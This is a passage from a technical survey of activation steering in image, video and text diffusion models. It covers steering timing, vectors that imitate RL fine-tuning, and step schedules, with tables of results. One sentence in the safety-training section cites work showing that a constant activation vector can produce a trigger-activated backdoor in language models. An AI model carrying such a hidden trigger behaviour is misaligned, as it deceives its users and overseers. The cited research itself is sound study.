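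Butt and colleagues reused steering directions across models with different numbers of steps. Their main argument, however, is that activations follow a curved path as an attribute changes gradually. They prompted FLUX.1-schnell for ordered series, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and found that the activations for the middle stages lay far from the straight line between the two ends. As its strength rose, a fixed vector therefore tended to leave the hair straight and then switch it abruptly to curls.

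They replaced the line with a curve. One small network assigns each activation a position z along the curve, and a second turns a position into a point g(z) in activation space. Steering by α adds

g(z + α) − g(z)

to the activation. If the curve is a straight line, g(z) = a + zw, this reduces to the familiar αw. If it bends, the direction of the push depends on how far along the series the image already is.

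Butt and colleagues fitted each curve to activations from one-step generation and applied it unchanged to four-step generation and to FLUX.1-dev with 50 steps. Compared with straight-line steering, the curves improved the FID against directly prompted images from 47.9 to 28.6 with one step, from 38.2 to 28.3 with four steps, and from 46.7 to 33.8 on FLUX.1-dev. A curve fitted at pure noise was thus still useful over 50 steps. They did not fit a new curve for each step, so it is unknown how much doing so would change the FID.

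### Steering that starts late

Zaleska and colleagues steered only after the first 15 steps. They explain that the probes were less accurate before that point and that later steering better preserved the structure of the original image. Probe accuracy matters for their method because the steering vectors come from the probes, so an inaccurate probe gives a poor direction. Otherwise, low probe accuracy is a weak reason to wait, since a property can be easy to change before it is easy to detect.

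Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, delay steering in order to change an image's style while keeping its content. They leave Stable Diffusion 1.5 unchanged and train a small network that turns the prompt into a code of 16 numbers. From this code come two vectors for each steered block, a and b, which change the block's normalized activations h by

s · f(t) · (a ⊙ h + b)

The symbol ⊙ means that each channel of h has its own multiplier. The user sets the strength s when generating an image. The gate f(t) rises smoothly from near 0 in the early steps towards 1 in the late steps. Training uses the ordinary denoising loss on about 250 paintings in the desired style and takes about 20 minutes.

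Wu and Summa measured content by the CLIP similarity between the steered and unsteered images, and style by how much closer the image came to the average painting in that style. They compared their method with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model through small changes to its weights, at settings where both kept about the same amount of content. For Art Nouveau, the results were:

| Strength s | Content kept | Style gain | Style gain with LoRA |
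|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.0125 | 0.0094 |
| 1.0 | 0.931 | 0.0240 | 0.0170 |
| 1.5 | 0.867 | 0.0449 | 0.0249 |

LoRA changes the weights and acts throughout the run, so we can infer little about timing from its lower scores. Wu and Summa's test without the gate is more relevant. They report that steering at all steps disrupted the content at high strengths and that style no longer increased steadily with s. But removing the gate also increases the total amount of steering. If f(t) averages one half over the run, uniform steering at the same s doubles that amount. A fairer test would lower s until both versions produced the same gain in style, and would include a gate that opens early and closes late.

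The content score also favours late steering by design. The sampler in these tests adds no new noise, so the steered and unsteered runs stay almost identical until steering starts, and a later start leaves them less time to diverge. Early steering could produce an equally good painting with a different composition and still get a worse score. The score suits someone restyling an existing picture, but it matters less to someone who only wants a good picture in that style.

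### Generators with only one step

Some distilled models turn pure noise into a finished image in a single run of the network, so there is no choice of when to add a steering vector. Distillation trains a fast model to imitate a slow one, and these models learn to produce one definite image instead of the average that an ordinary model predicts from pure noise.

A model with four denoising steps offers 15 ways to choose which steps to steer, while a one-step model offers only one. In the one-step model, the vector acts at t = 1, when the input is pure noise, and has to change layout and texture together. No later step can amplify the change or undo it, as later steps did with the dissolving sphere in Hong and colleagues' video experiment. The remaining choices are layer, position and strength.

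Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, worked with such a generator, DMD2, and concentrated on strength. Their method leaves an activation h alone when it looks harmless and steers it when it does not:

h' = (1 − g) · h + g · T(h)

T is any existing steering method, and g is a classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the activation belongs to the unwanted concept. The experiments used harmless concepts such as bananas and castles, to avoid publishing offensive images, and steered towards blurry pictures. Blurring an image because of the request's content is arguably closer to refusal than SHIFT's removal is, since the user can see that something has happened.

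For each of six concepts, the experiment used 32 prompts about the concept, 32 blurred versions of those prompts and 32 unrelated prompts. Without the classifier, a mean-difference vector in the U-Net's normalization layers blurred all images equally. With the classifier, images of the concept became much blurrier, while the others stayed closer to the originals. The blur usually spread beyond the object, so a picture of a banana on a table typically became blurry all over.

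A classifier of this kind determines whether to steer at all, which is separate from when to steer during denoising. SHIFT's gate and classifier serve the same purpose in a model with several denoising steps.

### Early for objects, late for style?

A common rule of thumb is to steer early to change objects and layout, and late to change style and texture, as the signal-to-noise argument would suggest. The methods above differ in so much besides timing that they do not amount to a test of it:

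| Source | Vector | Place | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konovalova and colleagues | One set, from the first step | Prompt tokens | All |
| Zaleska and colleagues | One per step | Self-attention | After the first 15 |
| Yeung and colleagues | Changes at six points | Cross-attention in the middle block | All |
| Wu and Summa | Depends on the prompt | Middle and later U-Net blocks | Mostly late |
| Butt and colleagues | One curve | Image tokens | All |
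| Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues | One per layer | Normalization layers | The only step |

For objects, the advice holds up fairly well. Snoopy disappeared only when SHIFT acted in the first half of the run, and Tinaz and colleagues could move objects reliably only in the early steps. Yeung and colleagues' prompt-switching results add some support. They switched to the new prompt after 9, 19, 29 or 39 of 50 steps, and the 90th percentile of the visible change in the edited region was 0.63, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.04, respectively. Switching ten steps earlier therefore added about 0.23 between steps 9 and 19, 0.25 between steps 19 and 29, and 0.11 between steps 29 and 39. The comparison is imperfect because percentiles do not subtract exactly and the new prompt stayed in place until the end of every run, but the three intervals are equally long.

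It is less clear when a person's apparent gender becomes fixed. Li and Chen found that in Stable Diffusion 2.1 this happens between about 16% and 20% of the way through the run. Zaleska and colleagues changed it in Stable Diffusion 1.5 by steering after step 15, which is 30% of the way through if they used 50 steps, a common setting for this model. If the two models behave alike, steering can change a property that fresh noise leaves unchanged. In that case, the last step at which steering works depends on the property, the strength of the steering and where in the network it is applied.

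The evidence on style is the least clear. Wu and Summa show that late steering can change style while keeping content, but they don't show that it works better than early steering. Tinaz and colleagues changed style more successfully in the middle steps than in the late ones. SHIFT suggests that early steering can be enough. When Konovalova and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style from FLUX.1-schnell, the share of images that GPT-4o classified as his style fell from 80% to 20%. They steered at all four steps, but if steering the prompt tokens is as ineffective for Van Gogh's style in the last two steps as it was for Snoopy, most of this effect came from the first two. Repeating the Snoopy experiment with Van Gogh's style would test this.

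## Can one constant set of vectors reproduce what reinforcement learning changes?

Each vector in the previous section represented a concept, such as Snoopy or curly hair. Meral and colleagues instead used steering vectors to imitate a whole round of training. They fitted separate vectors for early and late steps, so their results are also relevant to the choice of denoising step.

The training they imitated is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model generates images, a scoring program called the reward rates them, and training makes highly rated images more likely. The OCR reward compares the text in the picture with the text the prompt asked for. GenEval checks the number, colour and position of objects, while PickScore and HPSv2.1 predict which images people will prefer. The usual training method for SD3.5-M is Flow-GRPO, which *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching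 Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. It generates a group of images for each prompt, adding fresh noise during sampling so that they differ, and compares each image's score with the group's average. It then changes the weights to make the steps that produced above-average images more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

A weight change ΔW alters a layer's output by ΔW·z, where z is the layer's input, so its effect differs for every token of every prompt. Better text rendering seems to need this variation, since a food truck that reads "Tacos Save Lives" and a shield that reads "Honor Above All" need different letters. Meral and colleagues asked how much of the improvement would remain if the change were the same for every input.

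### Velocity matching

The experiment kept the original model frozen and added one vector to the output of each block. The vector depended on the block, the stream (image or prompt tokens), the guidance run (with or without the prompt) and the step bin (the early or late half of the steps), but not on the prompt's wording, the token or the starting noise. SD3.5-M has 47 block outputs across the two streams, each with 1,536 numbers, so two guidance runs and two bins give 188 vectors. These contain 288,768 numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA trained with RL.

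To fit the vectors s, they took finished images from the RL-tuned model, added noise up to a random level t, and ran both models on the result. Gradient descent then adjusted s to reduce the difference between the two predicted velocities:

L(s) = E ‖v_steered(x_t, t, prompt) − v_RL(x_t, t, prompt)‖²

The reward plays no part in this fit. As a baseline, they also computed mean-difference vectors, which are the RL-tuned model's activations minus the original model's, averaged over tokens, prompts and the noise levels in each bin. The table shows how much of the RL-tuned model's reward gain each kind of vector recovered on test prompts:

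| Model | Reward | Fitted vectors | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | 90.8% | 61.0% |
| SD3.5-M, no drift penalty | PickScore | 95.2% | 70.8% |
| SD3.5-M | OCR | 94.4% | 21.5% |
| SD3.5-M | GenEval | 95.9% | 12.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | 90.0% | 64.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | 96.3% | 79.0% |
| Wan2.1 (video) | HPSv3 | 111.9% | 59.3% |
| Wan2.2 (video) | Rule-based score | 89.8% | 60.8% |

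With the vectors added, Wan2.1 scores a higher reward than the RL-tuned model they were fitted to reproduce. This is possible because the vectors are fitted to match that model's velocities, and the remaining error in velocity can raise the reward as well as lower it. The evidence for video is more limited than the evidence for images. Meral and colleagues evaluated six RL-tuned video models and used the only two that had clearly improved on the reward.

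The steered model also succeeds in mostly the same cases as the RL-tuned model. In 641 GenEval cases, the original SD3.5-M failed and the RL-tuned model succeeded from the same starting noise. The steered model solved 91.4% of them, and the RL-tuned model solved 93.3% when run again with different noise. Steering also reproduced a side effect of RL. Training on PickScore reduced the variety among images for the same prompt to 51.7% of its original level, and steering reduced it to 52.2%.

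The mean-difference vectors underperformed for different reasons on PickScore and OCR. For PickScore, they pointed in roughly the right direction but were too short. Scaling them to the length of the fitted vectors raised the gain from 0.952 to 1.231 points, compared with 1.416 for the fitted vectors. For OCR, they pointed in the wrong direction. When Meral and colleagues removed the fitted vectors' component along the mean difference, 96% of the gain remained. The directions probably differ because averaging favours the largest changes in the activations, whereas fitting favours changes that affect the output.

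Meral and colleagues then used Flow-GRPO to train only the vectors, starting from zero, with SD3.5-M's weights frozen. These vectors reached 104.6% of the RL-tuned model's gain on OCR and 103.6% on PickScore. The fitted vectors' shortfall on these two rewards therefore comes from the fitting, not from using constant vectors. In a study with 25 raters, images made with the trained vectors did about as well as the RL-tuned models' images, with a 52% win rate for both rewards.

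### Reinforcement learning and new subjects

Autoregressive models give similar results. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained only steering vectors on mathematics and matched full RL fine-tuning on standard tests. They take this as support for the view that RL amplifies skills the model already has, and Meral and colleagues suggest the same for image generators. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) propose a related method that derives vectors directly from a LoRA's weight changes.

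If so, constant vectors should do worse when training teaches something new. Meral and colleagues tested this with DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a model on a few pictures of one subject. They invented six people, trained FLUX.1-dev to draw each one, and fitted steering vectors to the results. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in facial similarity, while a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered 81% to 91%. After RL, a LoRA of that size had no detectable advantage over the vectors on any of the image models they tested.

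The comparison between DreamBooth and RL changes both the training method and what the model learns. Supervised fine-tuning on something the model can already draw would separate their effects.

### When a vector matters and whether it must change

Meral and colleagues measured the contribution of each half of the run by adding only the early vectors or only the late ones to SD3.5-M:

| Vectors added | OCR gain | PickScore gain |
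|---|---|---|
| Early and late | 0.325 | 1.416 |
| Early only | 0.309 | 1.155 |
| Late only | 0.044 | 0.244 |

The early half of the steps covers only the first quarter of the denoising path, so it would produce a quarter of the total effect if only step width mattered. Per unit of the path, the early vectors improved the OCR score about 21 times as much as the late ones, and the PickScore 14 times as much. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the reward may not rise in proportion to the change in the image.

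The size of a letter may explain why spelling, which looks like fine detail, depends on early steps. A letter 32 pixels across covers 4 × 4 positions in SD3.5-M's compressed image, with 16 values at each, or 256 values in all. By the signal-to-noise formula given earlier, a feature of that size emerges by t = 0.75 if its contrast is about 0.19.

The late vectors were at a disadvantage in this test. Meral and colleagues fitted them on noisy versions of the RL-tuned model's finished images, in which the lettering was usually already right, so the training gave little signal for correcting errors from the early steps. Training late vectors directly on the reward would test late steering more fairly.

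Research on RL training also offers some evidence that early steps matter most. Savani and colleagues scored the clean image that SD3.5-M predicted at each step, and the PickScore rating changed most in the early steps. In *MixGRPO*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev on only four of its 25 steps at a time. Moving this four-step window from early to late steps during training served as the baseline. Always training on the first four steps achieved 76% of the baseline's gain on HPSv2.1 and 91% of its gain on ImageReward, another preference score. Placing the window at random achieved 96% and 79%, so the early steps were not clearly better. This is also weaker evidence about when to steer, because the trained weights act at every step when the model is used.

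Although early steps matter more, the vectors barely need to change over the run. For PickScore on SD3.5-M, Meral and colleagues varied the number of step bins:

| Step bins | Gain with vectors shared by both guidance runs | Gain with separate vectors for each run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.45 |

The RL-tuned model gained 1.61 in this comparison. One set of vectors for all 40 steps did almost as well as two sets, and four sets did no better. Training lengths varied, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Using separate vectors for the guidance runs helped more than using separate vectors for different steps.

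These results are compatible because a vector can matter more at some steps without needing to change between steps. Using one vector throughout loses much reward only when the ideal directions differ and both halves of the run matter. Suppose the ideal vector is (1, 0) in the early half and (0, 1) in the late half, and each half contributes a reward equal to its importance times the dot product of the chosen and ideal vectors. If the early half has importance 9 and the late half 1, two separate unit vectors earn 10, and the best single unit vector earns √(9² + 1²), or about 9.06. If both halves have importance 5, the best single vector earns only about 7.07. If the two ideal vectors are the same, a single vector earns as much as two, whatever the importances.

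In SD3.5-M, the low importance of late steps only partly explains why one set of vectors works nearly as well as two. Early vectors alone achieved 82% of the full PickScore gain, whereas a single set used throughout achieved 99% of the gain from two sets. The shared set therefore probably helps in the late steps too, unless it has a stronger effect early on than the early vectors do. Adding it to one half of the run at a time would show which explanation is right. SHIFT's reuse of one vector at all four steps was a weaker test, because steering had no effect at the last two.

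The average activation change caused by RL on PickScore shifts direction during denoising, with a cosine similarity of only 0.09 between the first five and the last five steps. This does not rule out a constant set of vectors, because quite different vectors can produce similar gains. Two fits for OCR that started from different points ended with a similarity of 0.33 and gained 0.317 and 0.324. The network also receives the noise level at every step, so the same vector can change the velocity in different ways as denoising proceeds.

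### One shift, different effects

An attention layer compares each image token's query with the keys of all tokens, and then averages the tokens' values, giving more weight to closer matches. In SD3.5-M, the image tokens attend to the prompt and to each other in the same layer. Let m be the share of an image token's attention that goes to the prompt. If steering moves every prompt key by the same vector δ_key and every prompt value by δ_value, the new share m′ and the new output o′ satisfy

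m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) · exp(q·δ_key/√d)

o′ − o = (m′ − m)(o_text − o_image) + m′δ_value

Here q is the image token's query, d is the number of entries in q, and o_text and o_image are the weighted averages of the original values within each group of tokens. For example, two image tokens might each give 20% of their attention to the prompt. If q·δ_key/√d is 1 for a token on a signboard and −1 for a token in the sky, the same shift raises the signboard token's share to 40% and lowers the sky token's to 8%. The signboard token then takes in more of o_text, which depends on the words in the prompt. The steering vector can therefore change how strongly the picture depends on the letters in the prompt, even though the vector contains no letters itself.

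The formula is exact only if all prompt keys shift by the same amount. In SD3.5-M, normalization layers make the shifts differ somewhat between tokens, so the prompt can influence the result in another way.

In separate cross-attention layers, where image tokens attend only to the prompt, adding the same vector to every key has no effect because it changes all of an image token's attention scores equally. Wan2.1 has such layers, and adding a constant vector only to the input of their keys recovered none of the HPSv3 gain. Adding a constant vector to the layers' whole text input, which also shifts the values, recovered about all of it.

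To test this route in SD3.5-M, Meral and colleagues ran the steered model normally, except that image tokens received the unsteered model's prompt keys and values. The vectors kept only 20.5% of their OCR gain and 10.5% of their PickScore gain. With the same substitution, the RL-tuned models kept 26.4% and 24.5% of their gains, so they depend on the same route. When the OCR-tuned model instead received prompt keys and values from the original model steered with the OCR vectors, it kept 95.2% of its gain, compared with 44.0% with the PickScore vectors.

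If prompt tokens lose their influence during the run in SD3.5-M, as they do in FLUX.1-schnell, changes to them have to come early, which may also help explain why the early steps matter. Vectors fitted only to the prompt tokens, the early steps and the prompted guidance run recovered 89.5% of the RL gain on OCR and 73.7% on PickScore, using an eighth as many numbers as the full set.

### Other models and other rewards

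The timing and attention experiments cover only SD3.5-M, and a smaller test on FLUX.1-dev suggests that their results may not apply to other models. In FLUX.1-dev's later blocks, where image and prompt tokens share one stream, adding the vectors only to image tokens raised the PickScore gain from 0.923 to 1.053, while adding them only to prompt tokens lowered it to 0.615.

All eight RL-tuned models were trained with policy gradients, the family of methods that includes Flow-GRPO. Meral and colleagues did not test models trained on pairs of preferred and rejected images, or models trained by passing gradients back through the reward. They also show only that constant vectors can produce most of the gain, not that the RL-tuned models themselves work through a constant shift.

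None of the eight models was trained for safety. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) did this using policy-gradient RL with a reward for safe images, and reduced nudity detections to 15, compared with 646 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Safety training looks harder to reproduce with a constant vector than training that makes every picture more attractive, because the model has to change its response to only some prompts. It may still be possible, since *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that in autoregressive models a constant vector was enough even for a backdoor, a behaviour that is supposed to appear only when the input contains a trigger.

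## When do topic, sentiment and style form in text diffusion, and should steering follow that timing?

The evidence from image models mostly favours steering early. It is less clear that this applies to text, because the order in which a text takes shape depends on which tokens the sampler keeps first. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) measured when topic, sentiment and style appear in four text diffusion models, then steered hardest at the steps where each property was forming. The models were LLaDA, Dream, and the much smaller MDLM and SEDD, which have 124 million parameters each. MDLM and SEDD share an architecture and training data but use different training losses.

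### Measuring when a property forms

Zhou and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 12,000 to 16,000 features on three or four layers of each model. To find the features for a property, they compared two sets of texts: sports and business news for topic, positive and negative film reviews for sentiment, and formal and informal writing for style. They masked 30%, 50% or 70% of each text and ran it through the model. They ranked the features by the difference in average activation between the two sets, divided by the typical spread within each set, and used the top 20 in each direction to represent the property. One of MDLM's sports features promotes words such as "midfield" and "winger".

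Next, each model generated 5,000 texts while Zhou and colleagues recorded these features at every step. They kept only the texts that a classifier confidently assigned to the target property, which for topic meant 7% to 18% of them. They divided the run into eight equal stretches of steps and calculated how much of the features' growth fell in each:

share of a stretch = max(0, rise in that stretch) / sum of max(0, rise) over all stretches

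Suppose there are four stretches, and a feature's average activation starts at 0 and is 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at the end of each. The changes are 0.6, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The fall counts as zero, so the shares of the total rise are 60%, 0%, 20% and 20%.

Zhou and colleagues call this growth "commitment", but it shows when a property becomes readable in the activations, not when it is settled.

### Four models compared

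| Model | Tokens and steps | Opening words supplied | Growth at the deepest layer studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 1,024 tokens in 1,024 steps | No | Topic is half grown after 2% of the steps and sentiment after 23% |
| SEDD | 1,024 tokens in 1,024 steps | No | 75% of topic growth falls in the first eighth |
| LLaDA | 64 tokens in 64 steps | Yes | The first eighth has about 72% of sentiment growth, but only 27% to 35% for topic and style |
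| Dream | 64 tokens in 256 steps | Yes | All growth falls in the last two eighths |

MDLM and SEDD fit the coarse-first account well. Many words in a text reflect its topic, and about 22 tokens are visible after 2% of MDLM's steps. If one token in five indicates the topic, as in the earlier example, 22 tokens reveal it with a probability above 99%. Sentiment depends on fewer words and forms later, but still earlier than a feature that grows in proportion to the number of visible tokens, which would be half formed halfway through the steps.

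MDLM's topic features are also more active at masked positions than at visible ones early in the run, which suggests that the model represents the topic of words it has yet to write. Its sentiment features at layer 5 instead respond mostly to words that are already visible. At layer 7, however, the sentiment features are also more active at masked positions early on, so the timing of a property depends partly on the layer examined.

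In LLaDA, sentiment forms before topic, the reverse of MDLM's order. This contradicts the idea that topic always forms first because it is inherently coarser. The prompts may explain the difference. LLaDA continued openings such as "I think this is" and "The experience was", which invite a judgement straight away but leave the subject open, while MDLM had no opening to continue. Giving LLaDA openings that introduce a subject without inviting an opinion would test whether the model or the prompts determine the order.

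The style results are less reliable on LLaDA and Dream than on the smaller models. Zhou and colleagues found only 263 clearly informal film reviews to choose features from. The resulting style profiles also changed considerably when they divided the run into four or 16 stretches instead of eight. The average cosine similarity was about 0.47, compared with at least 0.73 for topic and sentiment.

### Does Dream really form everything late?

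In Dream, the features for all three properties grow only in the last quarter of the steps, at every layer. This seems to contradict the coarse-first account most clearly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the features grow late because Dream's weights were initialized from an autoregressive model. But they tested no other model initialized this way, and it is not obvious why a tendency to write from left to right would delay all the growth until the last quarter. A model that filled in its answer from left to right at a steady pace would show growth throughout the run.

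The number of steps may provide a simpler explanation. Dream wrote 64 tokens in 256 steps, and a filled position stays filled, so at most 64 steps filled a position and at least 192 left the text unchanged. When a step fills nothing, the next step receives the same input. Dream does not receive the noise level separately, so it computes the same activations again and no feature can grow. The two stretches in which Dream's features grow contain 32 steps each, which together equal the maximum of 64 steps that can fill a position.

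This pattern would arise if the sampler spread the tokens evenly over the remaining steps but rounded the number per step down. With 64 masks and 256 steps left, that number is a quarter, which rounds to zero. It reaches one only when 64 steps remain. This is a hypothesis, because Zhou and colleagues do not report how many tokens each step filled. One could test it by running Dream with 64 steps, which gives the one step per token used in the demonstrations of *Dream-Coder 7B*, a related coding model, or by plotting feature growth against the number of filled positions.

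If the hypothesis is right, Dream's noise level stays at t = 1 for 192 steps and then falls to 0 over the last 64. Its features would start to grow as soon as the first words appeared, and the profile would provide no evidence about the influence of autoregressive weights. Steering during the first 192 steps would also have no effect on the text, because no kept token would carry the effect forward. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (Aigueperse, 2026) deliberately varies the pace at which the sampler keeps tokens during steering.

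### Guidance in a limited interval

Image researchers had already found that an intervention can work better when limited to part of the run. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, studied classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of a prompt or class label. Guidance usually has the same weight at every step. They found that it pushes images towards a few standard compositions at the highest noise levels, makes them crisper at middle levels, and has little effect at the lowest levels.

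Restricting guidance to the middle steps improved the FID of the largest ImageNet model tested from 1.81 to 1.40. The best setting used guidance at only 6 of 32 steps, between noise levels of about t = 0.62 and t = 0.16, but raised the guidance weight from 1.2 to 2.0. Halving or doubling the number of steps did not change the best interval in a smaller model. A schedule tied to noise levels can therefore carry over to runs of a different length, while the Dream example suggests that one tied to step numbers may not.

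Guidance changes the model's final prediction, whereas activation steering changes its internal computation, and FID heavily penalizes lost variety. The best interval for guidance may therefore not be the best one for a steering vector. But the experiment shows that an intervention can do the most harm and the most good at different steps, and Zhou and colleagues' schedule builds on this idea.

### How to divide a limited amount of steering

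Zhou and colleagues describe each step by two numbers. The gain s_t is the amount by which a unit of steering at step t increases the target property. The cost c_t indicates how strongly steering at that step disturbs the model's predictions. With strength α_t at each step, the problem is to minimize

½ · Σ c_t α_t²

while keeping the total effect, Σ s_t α_t, at or above a chosen target.

The downside of steering is measured by how far the steered model's predictions diverge from the unsteered ones. This divergence is zero without steering and cannot be negative, so for weak steering it grows with the square of the strength. Doubling the strength at one step doubles the gain but quadruples the divergence. It is therefore better to spread the steering somewhat across steps, even when one step is much more effective than the others.

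In the best schedule, a little more effect must cost the same at every step, since otherwise one could save by moving some steering from an expensive step to a cheap one. The extra cost per unit of effect is c_tα_t/s_t, so the best strength is

α_t ∝ s_t/c_t

Take four steps with gains of 4, 1, 1 and 0 and equal costs. The schedules below all have the same total cost:

| Schedule | Strengths | Total effect |
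|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6.00 |
| First three steps only | 1.15, 1.15, 1.15, 0 | 6.93 |
| First step only | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 8.00 |
| Proportional to gain | 1.89, 0.47, 0.47, 0 | 8.49 |

The best schedule has √2 times the effect of the uniform one, or the same effect at half the penalty. Steering only the first step works nearly as well, so most of the benefit here comes from finding the most effective step and little from tuning the strength at each step precisely.

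The general result gives the ratio ρ between the best effect and the uniform effect at equal cost:

ρ² = (Σ s_t²/c_t)(Σ c_t) / (Σ s_t)²

In the example, this is 18 × 4 / 6², or 2. If s_t/c_t is the same at every step, ρ is 1 and uniform steering is already best. The more s_t/c_t varies across steps, the more a schedule can help.

The result assumes that steering is weak, and it measures the harm from each step on texts that no earlier steering has changed. Strong steering may violate both assumptions. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues switched guidance on or off one step at a time, they consistently underestimated its harm, which suggests that the damage accumulates over consecutive steps. The formula also counts any divergence from the unsteered model's predictions as harm, even when a well-written text has simply moved from business to football.

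### From feature growth to a schedule

Calculating s_t and c_t directly would require following the effect of a small change through the rest of the run and through the network. Zhou and colleagues instead use the growth shares as a stand-in for the gains and assume that the cost varies little from step to step. The strength in each stretch is

α × (growth share of the stretch) / (largest growth share)

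In the earlier example with shares of 60%, 0%, 20% and 20%, the multipliers are 1, 0, 1/3 and 1/3. The paper calls this schedule adaptive, but the profile is measured once for each model, property and layer and then kept fixed, so the schedule does not react to the text being generated.

Zhou and colleagues reason that a feature is easiest to influence while the model is starting to use it. They acknowledge that they cannot prove this, and their own comparison of layers gives some reason for doubt. In MDLM, probes detected sentiment best at layer 8 and remained more accurate at layers 9 to 11 than at layers 5 to 7. But steering layers 5 to 7 changed the share of positive texts by 74 percentage points, compared with 60 points for layers 9 to 11. Steering therefore had a larger effect at the layers where probes were less accurate, and the same could be true of steps.

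Steering one stretch at a time and recording the change in the property and in quality would measure the effect of steering more directly than inferring it from features. On LLaDA, at the reported 1.25 seconds per steered text, 200 texts for each of eight stretches would take about 33 minutes. This test would miss damage that builds up across stretches.

### Why perplexity is a poor measure of damage on LLaDA

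To compare schedules, Zhou and colleagues needed a measure of how much steering harms the writing. A common choice is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

Here p is the probability that a separate language model, Qwen2-7B, gives to each token. Garbled text has high perplexity because it is hard to predict, but repetitive text is so predictable that it can have lower perplexity than good prose.

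Consider a 64-token text that repeats one eight-token phrase eight times. If each token of the first copy has a probability of 0.1 and each token of the later copies has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.5. LLaDA's average perplexity without steering is about 7.1, equivalent to a probability of 0.14 for every token. Judged by perplexity, the repetitive text would therefore seem much better written.

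Strong steering causes this kind of repetition in LLaDA. One steered text repeats the phrase "but not at the end of the game" and has a perplexity of 6, the same as an ordinary unsteered example. When Zhou and colleagues steered LLaDA only during the main interval of growth, average perplexity fell from 7.1 to 5.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6's fluency rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, also fell, from 3.56 to 2.64.

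Higher perplexity went with lower fluency on every model except LLaDA. The rank correlations were between −0.77 and −0.88 on the other three models and 0.21 on LLaDA. The share of two-word sequences that were not repeats was a much better guide to LLaDA's fluency, with a correlation of 0.93. Zhou and colleagues therefore judged LLaDA by fluency and the other models mainly by perplexity.

Average perplexity can also make most texts look worse than they are. Under uniform style steering, LLaDA's 200 texts had a mean perplexity of 93.3 and a standard deviation of 1,256. Those figures are consistent with one text having a perplexity of nearly 18,000 and the other 199 averaging about 4. A median would have avoided this distortion, but repetitive text would still have scored well.

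The steering score in Wang and colleagues' *DLM-Scope* has the same weakness, because it adds points when perplexity falls. A steering vector that makes LLaDA repeat itself could receive this bonus. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports that constant steering also makes the output of autoregressive models repetitive, and that gradually reducing the steering strength during generation lessens the problem.

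Claude's fluency ratings also have limits. Two of the researchers checked 100 of them, and their joint verdict matched Claude's 73% of the time. Before discussing their differences, the two agreed with each other on only 66%. Both could see the rating they were checking, which may have raised the agreement.

### Tests against uniform and interval-only steering

Zhou and colleagues compared the adaptive schedule with uniform steering and with an interval-only schedule based on work by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues. The interval-only schedule steers at full strength only during the shortest run of consecutive stretches that contains at least 80% of the growth. Zhou's team tested each property separately and in combination, using 200 texts at each whole-number strength from 1 to 20. For each method, they then chose the strength that gave the most control while still meeting a minimum standard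 of quality.

The table shows averages over the three properties steered separately. Control is a classifier's average confidence that the text has the target property.

| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Uniform | Interval only | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | Control | 34.2% | 89.5% | 89.6% | 89.1% |
| | Fluency | 2.32 | 2.06 | 2.07 | 2.15 |
| SEDD | Control | 33.4% | 97.7% | 96.5% | 89.1% |
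| | Fluency | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.17 |
| LLaDA | Control | 35.1% | 95.0% | 91.6% | 84.8% |
| | Fluency | 3.56 | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.97 |
| Dream | Control | 30.8% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| | Fluency | 3.75 | 2.05 | 2.08 | 2.21 |

The clearest evidence for adaptive steering comes from MDLM, where average perplexity fell from 86.3 with uniform steering to 59.7 and control was almost unchanged. On LLaDA, adaptive steering regained some fluency but lost about ten points of control. Part of that loss may come from the limit on steering strength, since the adaptive schedule worked best for sentiment and style at 20, the highest value tested. A stronger setting might have increased control further, probably with some loss of fluency.

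On Dream, every schedule based on sparse autoencoder features greatly reduced fluency, except that sentiment steering did little harm, with a fluency of 3.67 under the adaptive schedule. Topic steering achieved 100% control, but with a fluency of only 1.19 on a scale where 1 means incoherent. Such texts still passed the quality check, which in the detailed results for Dream required only a perplexity below 100.

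A plain difference-in-means vector, applied at every step, was sometimes the better choice. On Dream, it averaged 95.5% control with a fluency of 2.96. For sentiment on LLaDA, it achieved 91.0% control and a fluency of 3.56, compared with 85.4% and 3.52 for adaptive steering. But it did much worse for topic on LLaDA, with 28.6% control compared with 99.3% for adaptive steering. The choice of direction can therefore matter more than the schedule.

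Because the methods in the table differ in both control and quality, Zhou and colleagues also compared points along the whole range of strengths:

| Result | Adaptive against uniform | Adaptive against interval only |
|---|---|---|
| Better quality at equal control | 82.2% | 71.5% |
| Equal or better quality at equal α | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| More control at equal quality | 46.7% | 47.5% |

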